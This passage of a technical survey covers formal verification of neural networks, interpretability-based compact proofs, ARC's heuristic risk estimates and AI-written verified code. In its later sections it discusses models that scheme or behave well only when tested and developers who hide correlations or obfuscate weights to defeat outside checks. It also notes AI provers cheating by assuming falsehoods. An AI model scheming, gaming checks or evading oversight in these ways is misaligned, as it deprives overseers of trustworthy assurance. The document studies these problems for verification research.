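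NP-completeness concerns the worst case among all networks, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Isac and colleagues worked with networks of 300 neurons, which have about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of positive and negative signs. Their proofs averaged about 13,000 cases, because good bounds ruled out most combinations at once.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this may reduce its accuracy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on six image classifiers trained this way. One of them classified 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a tool could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same if every pixel value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes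 of 8/255, those figures were 57% and 35%. Across all six networks, 5% of the verification questions were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

### Whether verification is impossible in principle

A more radical objection, that computers cannot verify such systems at all, often rests on Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, such as those for Necula and Lee's packet filters.

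The theorem does not apply to a fixed network with a bounded set of inputs. In a ReLU network, once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can settle the question for that case. There are finitely many combinations of signs, so the search eventually ends. Networks with other non-linear functions can be checked in principle by trying every input, because there are finitely many digital inputs. However, a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images, too many for any computer to try.

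A language model is also a finite system if the lengths of its prompt and reply are limited and its way of choosing words is fixed. Its properties can become undecidable again when it controls other programs with no limit on their memory or running time. The parties could avoid this by including such limits in the specification, though verification would still take a lot of computation.

Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* to have found a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a string can be compressed. For a string x, K(x) is the size of the smallest program that prints x. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy in one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. His theorem is that, for any sound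 formal system T and all sufficiently large n, T cannot prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n".

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose T could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n. Then a program could list T's proofs, stop at the first that proves such a statement for a given n, and print its x. The program's length is a constant plus roughly the number of digits in n. For large n this is much less than n, so x has a description shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

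The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed formal verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity. It shows that T cannot prove the two statements together, because T cannot prove the one about complexity. T may still be able to prove P(x) alone, which is all that certifying compliance requires. Suppose the policy is that every output must begin with a 0. Half of all possible outputs comply, and many of them are extremely complex, yet anyone can prove compliance by looking at the first digit. More generally, if a program can check whether x complies, a record of that check is a proof of P(x), however complex x is.

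As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. If his conclusion were right, this would not help, because each proof would have to be in some fixed system T, and he concludes that some compliant cases have no such proof. His argument also concerns single outputs, whereas a safety specification usually covers every input. The proven obstacles to verifying a fixed network therefore concern the amount of computation required.

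### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, is the best public measure of how much computation these proofs take. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and none if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. As Ladner and colleagues report, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which calculates bounds but never splits and ran without a graphics processor, proved only 544. These are some of the sets of questions, with the winner's results:

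| Set of questions | Weights per network | Property | Time per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | A sentence classifier gives the same answer throughout a box of inputs | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | An aircraft system gives suitable advice for avoiding collisions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| ml4acopf | 4,000 to 680,000 | A predicted setting for a power grid stays close enough to its physical limits | 10 minutes on average | 68 of 69 |
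| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not alter its label | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | A generated picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 17 minutes on average | 20 of 21 |

The overall rate of 94% falls to 91% without the questions from safeNLP, which make up almost a third of the total and involve tiny networks. The winner settled only 38 of the 60 questions about the image classifiers trained for easier verification, which the organisers chose partly for their difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change.

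A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The cGAN networks are large, but they take only five numbers as input, and each verification question covers only a small range of each. A network with far fewer weights can be harder to verify if thousands of inputs can vary at once.

Teams also simplified several of the networks to suit the tools. For an object-detection benchmark, one team replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Another merged several networks for database searches into one because the tools did not conveniently support the original structure. The competition therefore shows what the tools can do with networks prepared for verification, which is an easier test than verifying a commercial model as it is.

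*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that learns extra constraints during the search. On four sets of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights, the extended verifier proved more properties in less time on average, and learning the constraints took at most 6% of the running time.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons occupy about 4 GB, before the tool stores any bounds. By dividing the weights between two graphics processors, they reduced peak memory use on wide networks by 34 to 39% without changing the bounds. But when the tool splits the problem into many cases, most of the memory holds adjustable slopes for individual neurons, which this method does not divide between the processors.

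### From small transformers to language models

Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to verify than a plain ReLU network. In its attention step, a transformer calculates how strongly each part of the input should affect the others, and to do so it multiplies pairs of values that both depend on the input. The graph of a product xy is a saddle-shaped surface, which no flat plane follows closely. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, for example, two valid upper limits are:

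xy ≤ 1 + x − y

xy ≤ 1 − x + y

At x = y = 0, both planes give an upper limit of 1, although the product is 0. Elsewhere one limit is often tighter than the other, so a tool would ideally use the lower one at each point. But it would then have to track both planes through the rest of the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that the number of planes and the running time would grow exponentially, making this approach infeasible for large transformers. The paper instead uses ReLU functions to represent the choice between planes.

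The 2026 competition included a set of questions about transformers, using two image classifiers with about 68,000 and 76,000 weights. Their designers at α,β-CROWN gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The classifiers correctly label about 60% of small images drawn from ten classes. The property to prove is that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255, and each question has a time limit of 100 seconds.

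Some cGAN networks in the competition also contain transformers, so its largest transformer may have been bigger than the two image classifiers, but it had at most 68 million weights. The language model that Anthropic used to test FlashProve has 400 billion weights, about 5,900 times that limit and more than five million times as many as the larger classifier.

The properties differ even more than the sizes do. Each transformer question concerns one image and tiny changes to it, whereas a ban on dangerous advice would have to cover every prompt, including prompts that have nothing in common. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model would in the worst case have to try every possible prompt, and there are far too many. The paper argues that practical verification needs sets of inputs with a structure that a tool can exploit, such as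 all texts that follow a certain grammar.

A tool with access to the weights can bound a network's outputs over a range of inputs at once, but text does not fit neatly into ranges. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and ranges wide enough to cover every token's list also cover countless lists that match no token. To prove a property over those ranges, the tool has to rule out failures on inputs that no user can type.

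The competition's safeNLP questions show how researchers currently get around this. They concern chatbots that should recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and medical chatbots that should not give harmful advice. A language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the result. The researchers collected variants of a sentence with the same meaning, found the smallest box containing their numerical forms, and asked tools to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the small classifier, and it does not apply to any rewording that the language model places outside the box.

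For full-sized language models, researchers offer other kinds of guarantee. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists methods that certify a filter around the model, give statistical guarantees for a particular distribution of prompts, or monitor the model's actions while it runs. None proves what the model's own computation does in the worst case. A developer could in theory build a model whose output changes only slowly as its input changes, which would make strong bounds easier to prove. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this limit prevents attention from focusing sharply on particular parts of a text, which a capable model needs to do.

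### Certificates that others can check

The competition requires tools to supply any counterexample they report, but it doesn't require them to supply proofs. The organisers can detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although two researchers created it in two months, mostly by having the AI model Claude write the code.

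Rivals would need more assurance than a verification tool's good track record. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that someone could deliberately exploit bugs and numerical imprecision in such a tool. It also notes that proving the tool correct would be close to infeasible, because mature tools are large and complex. A better solution is for the tool to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

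For the small network and the specification y ≤ 1.5, a certificate can start by assuming the opposite, that y is at least 1.5. It then splits into the two cases from before. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the network reduces to three equations:

h₁ = x₁ − x₂

h₂ = 0

y = h₁ + h₂

Adding the equations gives y = x₁ − x₂. This case is impossible because x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, while y would have to be at least 1.5. The certificate only needs to record the multipliers for the equations, here 1, 1 and 1, and the checker does the addition. The other case works the same way. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution.

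Isac and colleagues added this method to Marabou, a tool that handles each case by linear programming. Its certificates are trees in which each branching point records a split and each end point, or leaf, contains the multipliers that rule out one case. The checker confirms that the equations at the root match the network, that every split covers both possibilities, and that the multipliers in every leaf lead to a contradiction.

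A test of certificate production in the verifier Marabou covered 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou reported a proof for 113 of the 180 questions. Producing certificates added 5.7% to its running time on average, and checking a certificate took 66.5% less time than solving the question. The checker accepted every leaf, or individual case in the proof, in 97 of the 113 certificates. In the other 16, 77 leaves failed out of 1.46 million overall, probably because of rounding errors. A slower but more exact tool then proved each of the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were correct even where its certificates were faulty.

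The overhead was low, but the team measured it with several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds turned off, because it could not yet produce certificates for them. The overhead compared with the full tool is probably higher. The certificates also did not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search begins. The method works only for functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which excludes standard attention.

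Later work has addressed some of the weaknesses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make the certificates smaller. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses exact fractions so a checker can confirm each step without rounding. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a new version of Marabou's checker with a formal proof of its correctness. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, people then need to verify the checker instead of the whole tool. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from all competitors as a longer-term goal.

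These certificates can be much larger than the networks they describe. In Isac and colleagues' tests, the average certificate had about 13,000 leaves. A network with 300 neurons has at least 300 equations, and each leaf can contain a multiplier for every equation. Written out in full, a certificate of that size would contain about four million numbers, for a network with 13,000 weights.

The certificates also reveal the network's weights, as any ordinary proof about a network does. In the small example, the checker needs the equation h₁ = x₁ − x₂, whose coefficients are weights. Marabou's checker begins by comparing the equations at the root with the network.

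## Using interpretability to make proofs shorter

As in the example of small networks placed side by side, someone who understands a network can sometimes prove a claim about it by checking far fewer cases. Researchers would like to find similar shortcuts in trained networks. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's weights and internal values and try to describe the computation the weights carry out as an algorithm that people can follow.

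Such a description can replace case-by-case checking if it explains why the network treats many inputs alike. For example, if a network ignores the order of its inputs, a proof for one ordering covers all the others. The proof must also show from the weights that the network ignores the order, or bound how much the order matters.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. The main experiments used 151 models, each trained from a different random starting point to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention step, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

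The team set out to prove statements of this form:

(number of inputs that the model answers correctly) / 64⁴ ≥ b

This guarantee is weaker than the specifications discussed so far, which must hold for every input. If b is 95%, the model may still fail on up to 5% of inputs, and an adversary would look for those. The guarantee is stronger than a test score because the proof accounts for all 16.8 million inputs and involves no sampling error.

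Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a calculation, applied to any model of this design, never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model, which gives the value of b. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so the team measured the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 such calculations. The simplest is brute force, which runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. It requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

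To find shorter proofs, the researchers studied the weights of one model and then confirmed that the others work the same way. The attention step gives larger numbers more attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets roughly 480 times as much as 35. The model then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their attention, so it usually outputs the largest one. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, except that the model treats the last one slightly differently.

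One of the proofs uses the structure of the attention step to group inputs. For any given wrong answer, each number in the input adds one term to a total T, and the model avoids that wrong answer if T is negative. Leaving order aside, each term depends only on the number itself, the last number and the largest number. For the input 12, 5, 40, 7, this means:

T(12, 5, 40, 7) = ½ T(12, 12, 40, 7) + ½ T(5, 5, 40, 7)

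If the model answers both inputs on the right correctly, both of their totals are negative for every wrong answer. The total on the left is then negative too, so the model also gets that input right. Checking inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) is therefore enough. The order of the numbers has small effects, and the calculation assumes the worst one. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average.

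A still shorter proof relies on the model giving more weight to larger numbers. If the largest number is 40 and the third number is far below it, the exact value of the third number hardly matters. The proof can therefore check all sufficiently small numbers at once by assuming the most harmful contribution any of them could make. This proof takes about two million operations, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

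Part of that loss comes from bounding related quantities separately, which is also the weakness of interval bound propagation. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one part of the calculation to another before bounding each part. Without this step, the guarantee falls by half.

| Proof, for K = 4 | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
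|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treating small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving average effects | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Treating small numbers as a group, with rougher approximations of two parts of the model | 2 million | 28.3% |

The savings are larger for longer inputs. The team applied the same proofs to another 604 models, with K equal to 5, 10 or 20. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4%.

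### Why small unexplained errors add up

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of a network that it treats as unimportant. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Most researchers would accept this as good evidence that order does not matter. But it guarantees nothing about the original model, because the test was on a modified one. To give a guarantee, a proof has to account for the unexplained part instead of removing it, usually by assuming that it has the worst effect its size allows.

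An explanation can therefore be persuasive to researchers and still yield a poor bound. The account of attention and copying fits all 151 models, which average more than 99.9% accuracy, but the proofs that make the fullest use of it guarantee an accuracy of about 70% at best.

The gap widens when there are many small errors. Suppose that 10,000 parts of a network each deviate from the explanation by 0.001 in one direction or the other. If the directions are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. Without a proof that they cancel, the bound has to cover the case where they all point the same way, for a sum of 10.

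This happened even in the small transformers. A table of 64 by 64 scores determines how much attention each number receives. One simple pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the table, so replacing the table with this pattern causes little error. The table is a product of several matrices, and to save computation, the team also tried simplifying each matrix separately and assuming the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless.

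Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, because they cancel by chance, as heads and tails do over many coin tosses, and not through a mechanism that a proof could cite. If that is right, better interpretability would not remove the problem, because researchers could understand everything that can be explained and still have to assume the worst about the remaining errors.

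The size of the gap at least helps us judge the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on judging interpretability work, recommends these proofs for grading explanations, since accurate explanations lead to tighter bounds and simple ones to shorter proofs. The experiments partly support this. Among proofs that used the simple attention pattern, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that followed the pattern more closely, although even in the clearest case this accounted for only 41% of the variation.

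### How far the method has scaled

The first follow-ups also used small networks and mathematical tasks. Yip and colleagues (2024) studied modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 = 2. Their networks contained ReLU neurons, which the earlier transformers lacked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied group operations, a broad class of ways to combine two elements, including modular addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

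In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate writing the proofs, and tests it on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple English stories. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. Features are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. The crosscoder in the main experiments had 1,536 features and covered 17 points in the model.

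The proposed proof follows the features from layer to layer and keeps track of how far the description may be from the model's real activity. If eₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then:

eₗ ≤ c · eₗ₋₁ + d

Here c is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and d is the new error that arises in the layer. If c = 2 and d = 0.01 in every layer, and the description starts without error, the bound exceeds 10 after ten layers.

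Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. If one feature contributes 1 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1, the neuron's output is ReLU(0) = 0, but treating the features separately would give ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1. To avoid examining every combination, the proof follows only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total on average. Penalising overlaps during training raised this to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's errors in reproducing the model's activity by about 20%.

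The method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of ReLU neurons, but not for the whole language model. The trade-off between overlap and accuracy looked similar in models across three orders of magnitude in size, which is encouraging for the training technique. But the technique does not help with errors that grow from layer to layer, and larger models usually have more layers.

Progress also depends on interpretability. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory and helped fund the original experiments, published a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. In *AlgZoo*, the post introducing them, ARC wrote that the largest one it more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC's standard for understanding a network is stricter than that of most interpretability research, but proving a tight bound requires a strict one.

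### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate less if we give up worst-case guarantees and estimate what typically happens. ARC has worked for years on such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced the approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). In a heuristic argument, one assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, then revises the estimate.

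The small network from the previous section, for example, computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, each neuron is positive half the time. Someone who knows nothing else would estimate that both are positive a quarter of the time. But the neurons receive the same difference with opposite signs, so they can never both be positive, and someone who learns this would lower the estimate to zero. Unlike this estimate, a valid proof never has to change when someone adds a further fact.

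The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to apply this to rare disasters. Let M be a model and C a program that returns 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate how often C(M(x)) equals 1 when x is drawn from a given distribution of inputs. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's 2025 account of this research, gives an example in which C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds once in a million inputs and they are independent, a catastrophe occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs. Nobody could test that many, but testing each condition separately takes only about three million samples.

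The estimates have to come from the structure of the network, and an estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. ARC's kind of estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it changes its estimate only for the inputs it has checked, unless it also receives an argument that explains why the others should give the same output. This rule is useful against a model that behaves well whenever it is tested, because good behaviour on the test inputs does not count as evidence about other inputs.

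ARC conjectures that such an estimator, given a suitable explanation of a network, can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. The strongest published result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of plain layered networks without running any inputs through them. The algorithm starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. Versions that use more computation also track relationships among three or four neurons at a time.

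For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The method did particularly well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's error stayed below 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that.

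These results hold on average over random weights, and training makes weights far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained or deliberately manipulated networks will require access to the training history or to how the weights were chosen. ARC's earlier work on trained language models with one to four layers was less successful. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that analysed the weights beat simple sampling but did worse than the best methods that only ran the models.

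ARC has since opened a public competition for estimating the outputs of random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet use an analysis of how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it solves randomly generated maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

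### What a rival could accept

If both sides have agreed on a fixed program as the estimator, a rival can check that it was run correctly. "This estimator, given the committed weights and these arguments, returns one in a billion" is an exact statement that a developer could prove in zero knowledge. But the proof would not show that the model fails only once in a billion times.

The weak point is that the developer chooses the arguments. Suppose the three conditions in the example always occur together. The true rate of catastrophes is then one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A developer who knows about the connection can leave it out, and every step of the calculation will still be correct. An outsider could correct the estimate by supplying the missing argument, but would probably have to study the weights to find it.

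ARC does not require its estimator to check that an explanation is accurate. It has in mind a developer that builds the explanation alongside the model and wants to know the truth. For example, a training process might try many sets of weights and keep one that behaves unusually badly by chance. A program that watched the process could report this, but might have no short way to prove it. ARC considers an estimator that does not have to rely on such reports, but this would multiply the running time by the size of the network's description, which ARC does not expect to be practical. Rivals would therefore have to choose between trusting the explanation and running a computation that becomes impractical for large models.

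A dishonest developer could also disguise the network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, accepts that analysing the finished weights of a network disguised this way would be hopeless, and proposes watching the training process instead. In an exchange between rivals, the verifier would then need a trustworthy record of how the other side trained its model, and that record is likely to be as sensitive as the weights.

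Even an honest developer's explanation of a model could miss scheming, in which the model behaves well for now in order to pursue other aims later. A critic argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a search for explanations of a model's good performance has no particular reason to uncover scheming, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

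A rival could reasonably accept a heuristic estimate as one piece of evidence, especially if it trusts the developer's honesty more than its competence. An unfavourable estimate would also be credible, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's risks. If the analysis helps the developer find an input that causes a failure, anyone with access to the model can run that input to confirm it. But a low risk estimate from a developer with a motive to deceive is weaker evidence than a modest test on inputs that the verifier picks at random, because the test has a known margin of error. Heuristic arguments are most useful for events too rare to appear in tests, so a verifier cannot use tests to check them in those cases.

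### What an explanation gives away

Unlike heuristic arguments, compact proofs are sound, and a zero-knowledge proof of a shorter calculation would take less computation. A developer could publish the general argument and the calculation, keep the weights secret, and prove that the calculation gives the stated bound for the committed weights. The calculation would still reveal a good deal about the model. In one of Gross and colleagues' proofs, replacing part of the last number's influence with an average barely changes the bound. Anyone who reads the proof and sees the bound learns that this part of the model hardly depends on the last number.

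That is harmless for a model that finds the largest of four numbers. For a commercial model, an explanation good enough to give a tight bound might show competitors how its most valuable abilities work, and they could use the same methods in their own models. ARC's explanations would be less readable, since ARC expects them to be in a formal language and possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. But an explanation of that size could contain much of what is in the weights, and a rival could analyse it by computer.

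The developer could also hide the explanation by including it in the secret part of the zero-knowledge proof, so that the verifier would learn the bound but not why it holds. The general argument would then have to be in a form that a proof checker can verify, because the verifier could not read it.

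## Replacing the network with code that carries its own proof

A compact proof about a network still has to account for everything the network does, including what nobody can explain. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose avoiding this problem by replacing the trained network with verified code. The proof is then about the code, so unexplained behaviour in the network doesn't affect it.

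They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires. Machine learning already does this better than people for many tasks. Learned translators and chatbots outperform anything that people know how to program by hand.
2. Write the specification. People should keep control of this step, with AI helping them to find omissions.
3. Generate code that is meant to satisfy the specification.
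4. Generate a proof that the code does satisfy it.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and the proof. People had done both for seL4, an operating-system kernel, but only with enormous effort. AI would have to do the same work quickly and at scale. It would be allowed to write both, but not the program that checks the proof.

They don't expect the code to perform worse than the network, because they think the strength of neural networks is in learning. A small change to a network's weights changes its output slightly, so a training program can calculate which changes would reduce the error and improve the weights gradually. Changing one symbol in a Python program usually breaks it, so a search has to try separate programs one at a time. The network's advantage ends with training, and a conventional program that follows the same algorithm could then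 run just as fast.

The proposal to replace a network with provable code assumes that the network has learned something that can be written more simply than its weights. Anyone can mechanically translate a network into Python as a long list of multiplications and additions, but the result is as hard to verify as the network. The code needs a structure that a proof can use. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a language model could write such code directly, or that a second AI could study the trained network and reconstruct its algorithm.

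### Extracting programs from small networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested automatic reconstruction on very small networks. Their system, MIPS, takes a task defined by examples, trains a network on it and tries to turn the network into a Python program. The tasks, such as adding two binary numbers or keeping a running total, involve lists of 10 or 20 bits or whole numbers.

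The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time and keep a memory, called the hidden state:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the next item, hᵢ is the hidden state after reading it, and yᵢ is the output. Both f and g are small networks. MIPS works as follows:

1. It looks for the smallest network that gets every answer right on a test of 65,536 examples.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
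3. It looks for patterns in the hidden states. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, so the memory held only two bits of information. With a label for each cluster, f and g become lookup tables.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a Python loop.

The program for binary addition turned out to be the method taught in schools, in base two. It starts with the lowest digits. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers and c is the carry, then:

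output = 1 if an odd number of s, t and c are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if at least two of s, t and c are 1, otherwise 0

Michaud and colleagues translated this program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic prover, and added hints for the prover. Dafny then confirmed that the program adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly, ignoring a final carry that doesn't fit into ten bits.

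Proofs about loops usually rely on an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. For addition, let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the values of the first i digits of the two inputs, and Rᵢ the value of the first i digits of the output. A suitable invariant is:

Aᵢ + Bᵢ = Rᵢ + 2ⁱ · c

Both sides of the equation are 0 at the start. Each repetition preserves the equation because s + t + c equals the output digit plus twice the new carry. This short argument works for numbers of any length. Testing every pair would be feasible for ten-bit numbers, which have about a million pairs, but not for 64-bit numbers, which have about 10³⁸.

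This proof contains none of the network's weights. It covers only the extracted program, so the result would hold even if the network made mistakes on untested inputs.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from a few examples of each task, solved 30. The team had already removed tasks that its networks could not learn perfectly, so MIPS's success rate of about half measures only how often extraction works after successful training.

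Some extractions failed because the hidden states didn't form clean clusters. For example, the networks that found which of several digits occurs most often stored information on a continuous scale, which MIPS cannot turn into a table. In other cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and no simple formula fitted the result. Michaud and colleagues expect that improvements will fix many of these failures. But the networks were tiny, with a memory of at most 81 numbers, and many of the tasks have well-known algorithms. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could extract a skill that people have never managed to program.

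### AI that writes code and proof together

AI can also write both the code and its proof directly from a specification, which Tegmark calls vericoding. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications to measure how well language models do this. About 7,100 are in Lean, 3,000 in Dafny and 2,300 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to automatic solvers, while Lean usually requires more of it to be written out.

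One of the tasks is again to add two binary numbers. The specification requires the result to contain only 0s and 1s, and its value to equal the sum of the two inputs. The model must supply both the function and the proof. If the checker rejects the answer, the model sees the error messages and tries again, with five attempts for most tasks. The researchers also blocked known ways of cheating, such as telling the checker to assume something false, which would let the model prove anything.

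| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gave the success rates as 82%, 44% and 27%, which are the combined results of all nine models. Combining them is reasonable for a developer who can run several models and keep any answer that the checker accepts, but it overstates what one model can do. He also said that success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, but this compares one model's score with a combined score. The best single model had reached 89%.

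Some successes were less meaningful than they appeared. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of accepted solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language.

AI provers have since improved considerably. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, reported that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of its tasks in Dafny and 12% in Lean. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reported that the EasyProver system had settled all 77 of AlgoVeri's Lean tasks. The results are not directly comparable, because EasyProver only had to prove or disprove statements about existing code.

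EasyProver uses Anthropic's Fable 5 model without any further training. One agent, a running copy of the model, breaks a proof into smaller claims and gives them to other agents, more than 300 in the hardest cases. EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems from a benchmark based on the Putnam mathematics competition. It also settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of small verified programs. When VERINA appeared in 2025, the best model completed 4.9% of the proofs.

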